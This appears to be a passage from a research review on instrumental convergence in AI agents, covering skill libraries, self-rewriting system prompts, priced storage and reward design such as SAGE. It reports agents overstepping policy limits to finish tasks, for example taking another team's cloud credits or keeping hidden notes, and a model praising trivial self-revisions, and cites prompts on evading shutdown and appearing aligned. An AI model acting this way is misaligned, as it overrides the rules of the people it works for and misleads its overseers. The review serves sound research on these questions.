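The goal change in the last column is a change in the task, such as from mining diamonds to building houses. A change that also removed the value placed on storing would stop the third agent too. The simplest test makes the change without warning. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their final goals, so an agent that knew a change was coming might try to prevent it, which would complicate the result. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, 2025) presents a paper by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that instrumental rationality doesn't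 require an agent to preserve its goals. If this argument is right, a rational agent need not resist the change, but a test without warning doesn't depend on whether it is.

An agent that saves files on its last task still may not value saving for its own sake. It may not know that the task is its last, or it may save files out of habit. Salib describes a game-playing agent, trained to open chests with keys, that kept collecting keys when it already had more than it could use. It is hard to tell from the collecting alone whether that was a goal or a habit. Omohundro expected that an agent with a real reason to improve itself would treat barriers as problems to solve. If saving a file began to require several extra steps, an agent with only a habit would probably give up sooner than one that wanted the file.

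## Do agents stop accumulating when they are free to stop?

A growing library can reveal something about a model's aims only if the model could have kept it smaller. The systems described so far fall into three groups according to who decides whether the library grows:

- **The harness decides.** Voyager stores every program that passes its check, and JARVIS-1 stores every successful plan until its memory is full. LAGO and DreamCoder have stricter admission rules, but their designers wrote those too.
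- **The prompt decides.** Voyager's curriculum prompt asks for as many diverse things as possible, which keeps producing new programs to store. A prompt can also hold growth back. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes a system that tells the model to skip an experience rather than turn it into a weak or redundant skill.
- **The model decides.** In *ContinualSkillBench*, agents may create or revise skills after each task, or leave the library alone.

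If the harness or the prompt determines what the agent saves, the size of the library is little evidence of the model's own tendency to accumulate. Even a small library built under the SkillsVote prompt wouldn't be evidence of restraint by the model.

*ContinualSkillBench* is more informative, because GPT-4o wrote nearly twice as many skills as GPT-5.3-Codex on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that models differed greatly in how much they saved in SEAR. But Guan and colleagues mention no penalty for saving a skill, and their harness supplies tools for creating and modifying skills, so an agent that aims only to complete its tasks has little reason not to save them.

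In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents solving visual puzzles could keep a raw record of an episode, delete a record, or condense several into a general lesson. They mostly kept the raw records, and solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to condense their records every round. The agents were selective about rewriting their memories, but the experiment gave them little reason to store less.

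### Permission to stop

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the text a harness puts at the start of every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, rejected it, or declared that it had finished. If it never declared that it had finished, the run normally ended after 20 versions.

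The models worked under three instructions. One assigned no goal, with a note that the model might decide to do nothing. Another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to create a better version of itself and left it to define "better". All three allowed the model to stop. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished, and the share of drafts the model rejected.

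| Model | No goal | Be happier | Be better | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov manually extended one of GPT-4o's "be better" runs to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped.

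Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. That fits the Claude models, but the instruction made a large difference to the other four, which together stopped in nine of twelve runs with no goal, three of twelve when asked to be happier, and one of twelve when asked to be better. Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 always stopped when they had no goal, so their long runs under the "be better" instruction look more like instruction-following than a general tendency to improve.

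The tools themselves probably encouraged changes too. Even when given no goal, every model adopted at least one new prompt in every run, although the instruction allowed it to do nothing. A keyword search of the 134 prompts from these runs found no mention of power-seeking, self-preservation or acquiring resources. The search could have missed other wordings, but the prompts mostly listed values such as honesty and curiosity.

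Agents that kept revising their prompts didn't always accumulate anything. Over GPT-4o's 101 versions, the prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, while about 30% of its distinct words changed with each revision. One revision mainly swapped labels and adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", and GPT-4o called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 adopted a version that only added "health literacy" to a list. GPT-5.1's prompts did grow when it was trying to be happier, in one case to about 2,800 words.

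### Were the later versions better?

To find out whether the changes helped, Stroganov took test questions that the models had written for themselves in the "be better" runs. Each model answered its questions again under an old prompt and under its replacement. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if the two matched. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro because it was no longer available.

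| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models that kept going gained little from it. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from the model's older prompts.

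Most of the Claude models' good results came from comparing their first version with no prompt. Only six comparisons involved later versions. Two came out better, two came out worse, and two had no consistent verdict. Six comparisons are too few to show that the models stopped at the right time, but these give no sign that the models stopped too early.

GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because its verdict depended on the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. This could mean that the answers were equally good or that GPT-4o is a poor judge. Either way, a model that can't tell whether a revision helped has no good basis for deciding when to stop. In their 631 notes on "be better" revisions, the models never mentioned that the result of a single test conversation might be due to chance. GPT-4o ran fewer than three test conversations per version, compared with 14 for Opus and 18 for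 Sonnet.

A system prompt differs from a skill library because each new version replaces the last. The models also had no other task, so unnecessary revisions took no time away from other work. Each condition had only three runs, and the 20-version limit may have cut some short. One Grok-4 run stopped at exactly 20 versions, and a context limit ended all three of Grok-4's "be better" runs at 18 or 19.

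### When storage is scarce

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) came closer to the test that skill libraries need. Its agents faced a stream of 60 numerical problems of eight types and could write at most three reusable scripts. An agent that had a script for one type could use it on every later problem of that type. Three of the types made up 85% of the problems on average, but the agent didn't know which ones. An agent that wrote a script for the first problem it saw might waste one of its three chances on a type that rarely came up again.

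The researchers also turned the same streams into a game with coloured balls. The agent could keep only three colours, and keeping a ball earned one point for that ball and one for every later ball of the same colour. They also tested two intermediate versions. In one, the agent claimed a type of problem without writing code. In the other, it had to submit code, but nobody checked it. The table shows how often an agent that used one of its three chances did so the first time it saw that type or colour, across 24 streams.

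| Model | Coloured balls | Claim without code | Claim with unchecked code | Working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited for a colour to come up again when the task used balls, but they almost never waited when they had to write working scripts. Opus's reasoning about the balls mentioned gathering more information, while its reasoning about the scripts focused on the immediate problem.

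The difference between versions is more revealing than the high rates for scripts. On these streams, waiting for a second appearance earns about 43 points, compared with 35 for choosing at first sight. But the agents didn't know how uneven the streams were. Wang and Xu calculate that an agent with no initial information about which types were common would expect 37.0 points from waiting and 36.7 from choosing immediately. Writing a script at first sight was therefore reasonable given what the agents knew, but this doesn't explain why the same models waited much more often in the version with balls.

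The models may write a script immediately because it also solves the current problem, which they could rarely solve by hand. An agent that ignored future problems would do the same. If so, the library would grow as a by-product of solving the current task, as Voyager's does.

A model can store too little as well as too much. GPT-5.4-mini wrote no scripts in 13 of the 24 streams and averaged about one per stream, even though common types of problem came up repeatedly.

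### When storage has a price

In a further test with Haiku, Wang and Xu charged the model for each purchase and told it the price. Haiku could buy a colour, or a type of problem if it submitted code, and then earned one point each time that colour or type came up. They varied the price and the number of purchases allowed.

At a price of 24 points, buying was almost never profitable. Even a player who knew the whole stream in advance would have averaged only 0.1 points of profit. With one purchase allowed, Haiku still bought something in every stream, in both versions. On average, a colour brought in 13.5 points, a loss of 10.5, and a type of problem brought in 9.9, a loss of 14.1.

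Wang and Xu emphasise that Haiku became more selective about balls as the price rose. The chance that it would buy a colour at first sight fell from 14% when purchases were free to 1% at a price of 24. With code, that chance fell only from 100% to 85%. However, higher prices only delayed Haiku's purchases of balls and did not prevent them. A rational player would have refused to buy in nearly every stream, and declining carried no penalty.

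An agent that stored skills only to serve its goal would have stopped buying at this price. Haiku kept buying, but it also overpaid for coloured balls, which gave it no new ability. It is therefore more likely that Haiku was bad at weighing the price or assumed it should use its allowance than that it valued storing skills for its own sake.

The price test covers only one small model and uses artificial problems. The two GPT models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which might have made them less careful. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) supports the idea that poor judgement is a common problem. It found that agents failed to explore optimally even in simple settings where each extra step had a cost, and that giving them explicit probabilities helped them adapt their decisions.

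### Do agents take resources to finish a task?

Acquiring resources is another standard example of an instrumental goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would take resources, resist shutdown or use similar shortcuts to complete ordinary office and engineering tasks. The agents worked in a computer terminal with realistic files, policies and tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and the prompt never suggested the shortcut.

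The study used seven tasks, each in eight variants that changed details such as whether the policy allowed the shortcut and whether the official procedure could succeed. Ten models each attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs. An automatic scorer found shortcuts in 84 runs. The researchers added two runs by Kimi K2.6 that the scorer had marked invalid because of environment problems, which brought the total to 86, or 5.1%. Other models reviewed the records of those 86 runs and supported the finding in 83, but the researchers kept all 86 in the total.

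Gemini 3 Flash took a shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took one. The Gemini rates remained higher whichever task the researchers left out, but seven tasks are too few for firm conclusions about the two companies' models in general.

Agents took the shortcut much more often when it was useful. When the policy forbade the shortcut but the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. The number rose to 37 when the official procedure couldn't succeed. When the policy allowed the shortcut, the number was about 17 if the shortcut helped with the task and about 1 if it didn't. Telling the agents that success was critical had no overall effect.

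Three of the tasks involved acquiring resources: moving funds into a restricted reserve, taking cloud credits from another team, and using an account with greater privileges. Of the 86 cases, 73 came from three tasks, and only one of those, the cloud credits task, involved acquiring resources. The other two resource tasks and two unrelated tasks together produced the remaining 13 cases, so the models showed no general readiness to gather resources.

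In one run involving cloud credits, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the official procedure, and took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage and reported it instead. The benchmark records whether an agent made an unauthorised transfer, but not whether it took more than the task required. Taking more than required would be better evidence of accumulation for its own sake.

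No task measured whether agents try to improve themselves without being asked. The closest one gave an agent a queue of customer support tickets and an approved way to leave notes for the next day, then checked whether it kept hidden notes instead. That tests whether an agent follows the rules about where to save information. The task gave the agent a reason to save notes, and the agent had no opportunity to build skills nobody had requested.

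### A drive, an instruction or poor judgement?

A drive to gain abilities is the weakest of the three explanations. It doesn't explain why models stopped rewriting their prompts in 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, or why Haiku overpaid for balls as well as for code. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* did take shortcuts to reach a goal, but the prompt had given them that goal, and they almost never took a shortcut that didn't help them reach it.

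Literal instruction-following better explains the behaviour of Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, which stopped reliably when they had no goal and rarely or never when asked to create a better version of themselves. Instructions also changed the behaviour of the two Gemini models. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder to report the problem instead of breaking the policy reduced this to 4 of 18.

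But Haiku bought something at a loss without being instructed to, and GPT-4o never stopped revising in two of its three runs without a goal. Poor judgement of diminishing returns best explains these cases. GPT-4o also wrote the larger library in *ContinualSkillBench* and used it less, which suggests a more general difficulty recognising when an addition is worthwhile.

Newer models can have this difficulty too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the ability to delete it, and measured its accuracy on visual puzzles over 400 steps.

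| Model | No memory | Best accuracy with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, and two ended up worse than they had been with no memory. An agent that kept its memory only because it helped would have done better to stop changing it near the peak. But it would have had to notice that its changes had begun to hurt its performance, which is difficult when every puzzle is different.

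Excessive storage might also come from a habit of writing code or saving files that the model picked up during training, rather than from poor judgement. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat Wang and Xu's price test with only a few problems left and tell the model exactly how much a script would earn. A model that had only misjudged the benefit should then stop buying, while one acting out of habit might continue.

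## Can training turn storing skills into a goal in itself?

The agents in the last section's experiments kept the same weights while they stored things, so saving a skill changed the files on disk but not the model's tendency to save another. Reinforcement learning can change that tendency. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. If saving skills tends to go with high scores, the model may learn to save more of them, and deleting the library won't remove that tendency.

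### What SAGE pays for

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SAGE to train a model to write and reuse skills. The tasks come from AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each containing three tasks with similar instructions. For example, one task is to text the user's parents and siblings who have no Venmo account, and the next is to do the same for siblings and roommates.

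The untrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, was too poor at writing skills to learn much from its own attempts. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

1. The harness picks two tasks from one scenario and gives the agent an empty library.
2. On the first task, the agent writes functions and calls them immediately. Those that run without an error go into the library.
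3. The agent starts the second task with these functions in its prompt.
4. An automatic check scores each task from 0 to 1, and the training software adds any bonuses.
5. The software compares eight attempts at the same pair of tasks and adjusts the weights in favour of the attempts with above-average rewards.

The rewards for the two tasks are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u,$$

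where $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the scores from the check, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is 1 if the agent used a function from the first task in the second. (An agent that ends a task without writing any code also loses a point.)

The agent earns a bonus on the first task only if it succeeds at both tasks and uses a function from the first in the second. The bonus is the same whether it reuses one function or five, and the agent gets no reward or penalty for writing a function it never reuses.

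In the Venmo example, the trained agent wrote five functions during the first task and called all five in the second. The table gives the results on AppWorld's standard test tasks. SAGE builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
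| GRPO after imitating Claude, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, library left empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

According to the paper's abstract, SAGE used 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer tokens. Those figures compare the first row with the last. The last two rows are a better test of the library because they use the same trained model, and in that comparison the library saves about 24% of both steps and tokens. Most of the remaining token saving probably comes from imitating Claude, since the agent in the second row had no library and used even fewer tokens than SAGE.

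The library hardly changed the share of tasks completed, but it raised the share of fully completed scenarios by 5.9 points. Successes must therefore have been more concentrated within scenarios, perhaps because tasks that share functions tend to succeed or fail together. In these tests, the harness was also given the task groupings. When the harness instead had to search all the stored skills by embedding, the agent completed 66.3% of tasks and 56.0% of scenarios.

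Training changed how much the agent stored. The untrained model wrote more functions than the SAGE model but used fewer of them. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the reuse bonus, which stored and used fewer functions than SAGE and completed 55.4% of scenarios. That version got no extra reward on the first task for writing a function that helped with the second. This suggests that a reuse bonus can increase storing, but the averages come from repeated tests of one trained model per method, and another training run might give different results. The prompt also told the agent to define a new function whenever the library had no suitable one, so these results don't show what it would store without that instruction.

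### SkillRL and Skill1

Two other systems train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Their skills are written advice instead of code.

In *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 writes the skills, not the model being trained. After each round of validation, the harness identifies types of task with low success rates, shows o3 some of the failures and adds the skills o3 proposes. The library grew from 55 skills to 100. The trained model receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, so it can learn to use skills but not to store them. It completed 89.9% of tasks with the growing library, compared with 84.4% when the library stayed fixed during training.

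Skill1, from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, trains one model to search the library, choose a skill, attempt the task and then write a new skill. The reward for writing is

$$R^{\text{write}} = r - \hat{U},$$

where $r$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. $\hat{U}$ is the best record among the five skills that the search returned, and each skill's record is a running average of success on tasks for which the search returned it. If the best record is 0.9, a success earns 0.1 and a failure earns −0.9.

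Shi and colleagues use this reward because they can't yet know how much the new skill will help. But the reward doesn't depend on the skill's text or its later use, so a clear skill and a useless one written after identical attempts would earn the same amount. The reward still seems to help, since success fell from 97.5% to 94.9% without it.

| System | Who writes the skills? | Reward for writing | Reward for later use | When the library grows |
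|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | The trained model | None unless a later task uses the skill | A bonus if the later task succeeds | When a new function runs without an error |
| SkillRL | o3 | None | Only through task success | When a type of task has a low success rate |
| Skill1 | The trained model | Current success minus the best existing record | Only through task success | After every successful attempt |

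Skill1's library reached its limit of 5,000 skills by step 100 of training. As in Voyager, this growth comes from the harness, which prompts the model for a skill after every attempt and saves one after every success.

A more direct way to reward writing skills is to measure a skill's effect. The system in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a task with a skill before and after an edit, then bases the edit's reward on the difference in results. This takes extra runs, but a useless edit should earn nothing on average.

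### Paying for skills or for their reuse

Suppose an agent writes one good function during the first of two tasks and has a 60% chance of using it in the second. It can also write extra functions, each with an independent 5% chance of being used in the second task. Both tasks succeed either way. One designer gives a reward of 0.2 for every function the agent writes. Another gives a reuse bonus of 1 if the agent uses at least one of these functions in the second task, as SAGE does. With $n$ extra functions, the expected reuse bonus is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.95^n$.

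| Functions written | Bonus for writing | Expected bonus for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 good and 4 extra | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 good and 9 extra | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The writing bonus adds 0.2 to the reward for every extra function, regardless of how many the agent has already written. The reuse bonus adds about 0.02 for the first extra function and less for each one after that. If the reward also subtracted 0.03 for each function written, surplus functions would still increase the total under the writing bonus but reduce it under the reuse bonus. SAGE's reward has no such penalty, so even its reuse bonus gives the agent a slight incentive to write surplus functions.

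SAGE's bonus is more likely to encourage unnecessary use of skills than unnecessary storage. A successful second task earns a reward of 1 if the agent works from scratch and 2 if it calls an old function, even if the function saved no effort. If each reused function earned a separate bonus, the agent could split one function into five and earn five bonuses.

Designers of other memory systems have tried to prevent unnecessary storage. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, trained a model to record useful facts from long interactions. They point out that rewarding recall alone encourages storing everything, so their reward also includes questions about things the memory shouldn't contain, such as generic encouragement from an assistant, and a penalty if the memory grows too fast. They didn't test the penalty separately, so its effect is unknown. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) rewards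 compact memories, and *CMI-Mem* (2026) reduces the reward when a model adds the same content repeatedly.

These measures address a flaw in the reward. A model that stores everything because storing pays has learned exactly what its designers rewarded.

### When the means stops helping

A model could also learn to store skills because they help with later tasks, then keep storing them when they no longer help. Storing would then have changed from an instrumental goal to a final one.

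*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a related mistake in reward functions. Someone may eat vegetables only for their health, but a system that learns its reward from that person's behaviour may treat eating vegetables as valuable in itself. The paper gives a simple example in which optimising such a reward leads to very bad outcomes. A bonus for every skill written also treats a means as an end. The stronger hypothesis about trained agents is that a model could come to value the means even if it were rewarded only for the end.

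Training could turn storing skills into a goal in itself because it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that, during training, tasks where the stored skills are useful always follow, and storing a skill never lowers the reward. An agent that stores skills because it expects to use them will then behave just like one that always stores them, or one that values a large library. All three earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first.

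SAGE's training isn't quite so uniform, because the second task is always the last and new functions earn no bonus there. The agent could learn to write fewer functions whenever its library already has some, regardless of how many tasks remain. That habit would work in training but lead to mistakes elsewhere, such as storing too little when the agent starts a long series of new tasks with a half-full library.

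Even an agent that always stores skills may not value them. Like Salib's key-collecting agent, it may only have a habit, such as saving a file whenever a task ends.

A model can learn a habit of storing notes even when training doesn't reward it for completing tasks. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, trained small models to keep notes in files, because the harness periodically cleared their context. A larger model scored each word by how likely it would have been to write the same word, and the training included no reward for completing tasks. The notes can still be useful, and the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. But this kind of training can teach a model to write notes without checking whether a particular note helped.

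### Testing a trained agent on its last task

Researchers could test this directly by training an agent as SAGE does, then telling it that no more tasks will follow and that the harness will delete its library. They would then compare how much it stores with the amount it stores when it expects more tasks.

SAGE would need two changes before it could test this. Its agent writes functions to do the current task, so even on the last task it can have a good reason to write one. The harness should stop saving functions automatically and give the agent a separate save command, so that researchers can count its decisions to store. The prompt should also permit saving without asking for it, since otherwise the agent may only be following instructions.

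Running the same test on the model from before reinforcement learning would show what the training changed. Suppose that model saves two functions when more tasks will follow and one when none will. If the trained agent saves four when more tasks will follow and still saves one when none will, training has made it more responsive to future use. If it saves four in both cases, training has made it save more regardless of future use.

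The second result would fit the hypothesis, but the agent might also have ignored or misunderstood the announcement. Researchers could train another copy on task series of different lengths, announcing the length each time. If that copy stops saving on the last task, the first agent probably kept saving because such an announcement had never mattered in its training.

Next, the researchers could make each save use up steps that the agent needs for its current task. An agent that gives up success on its last task to save functions isn't saving only when it has steps to spare, though a strong habit could have the same effect. The researchers could then disable the save command but leave other ways to write files. If the agent repeatedly found new ways to save functions that it knew no one would use, a goal would explain this better than a habit.

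No published study appears to have run this test on an agent trained to store skills, although one may exist in such a fast-growing literature. *AutoMem* (2026) shows that training doesn't always make agents store more relative to how often they search their memory. In three games, training reduced memory writes per search by 54% to 72%. The agent may have searched more rather than written less, so this doesn't show that it stored less overall.

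### Instrumental behaviour during OLMo-3's training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) looked for other instrumental behaviour over the course of training. The study used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from different stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running the model's code.

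The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Checkpoint | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
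| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour rises early in RLVR and then falls. The early rise is doubtful, because the rate was already 38.2% before RLVR began and stayed between 34% and 41% at every other checkpoint they tested up to step 450. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint, where only nine more responses showed the behaviour than at the checkpoint before.

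The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the imitation stage and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental behaviour and 3 started. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested only those two stages.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at step 200, so the scores are least reliable where the rate peaks. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, they may have run out of tokens before proposing a plan, which could lower the rate by itself. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour, including one with a request for steps "humans may not immediately notice". All the prompts test what the model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do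 as an agent.

None of the prompts tests whether a model stores skills or tries to gain abilities. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a reward for correct answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. But SAGE's reward gives the agent a reason to store things for later, so the fall in OLMo-3 is weak evidence about what training like SAGE's would do. Researchers could learn more by saving checkpoints throughout SAGE's training and giving each one the last-task test.
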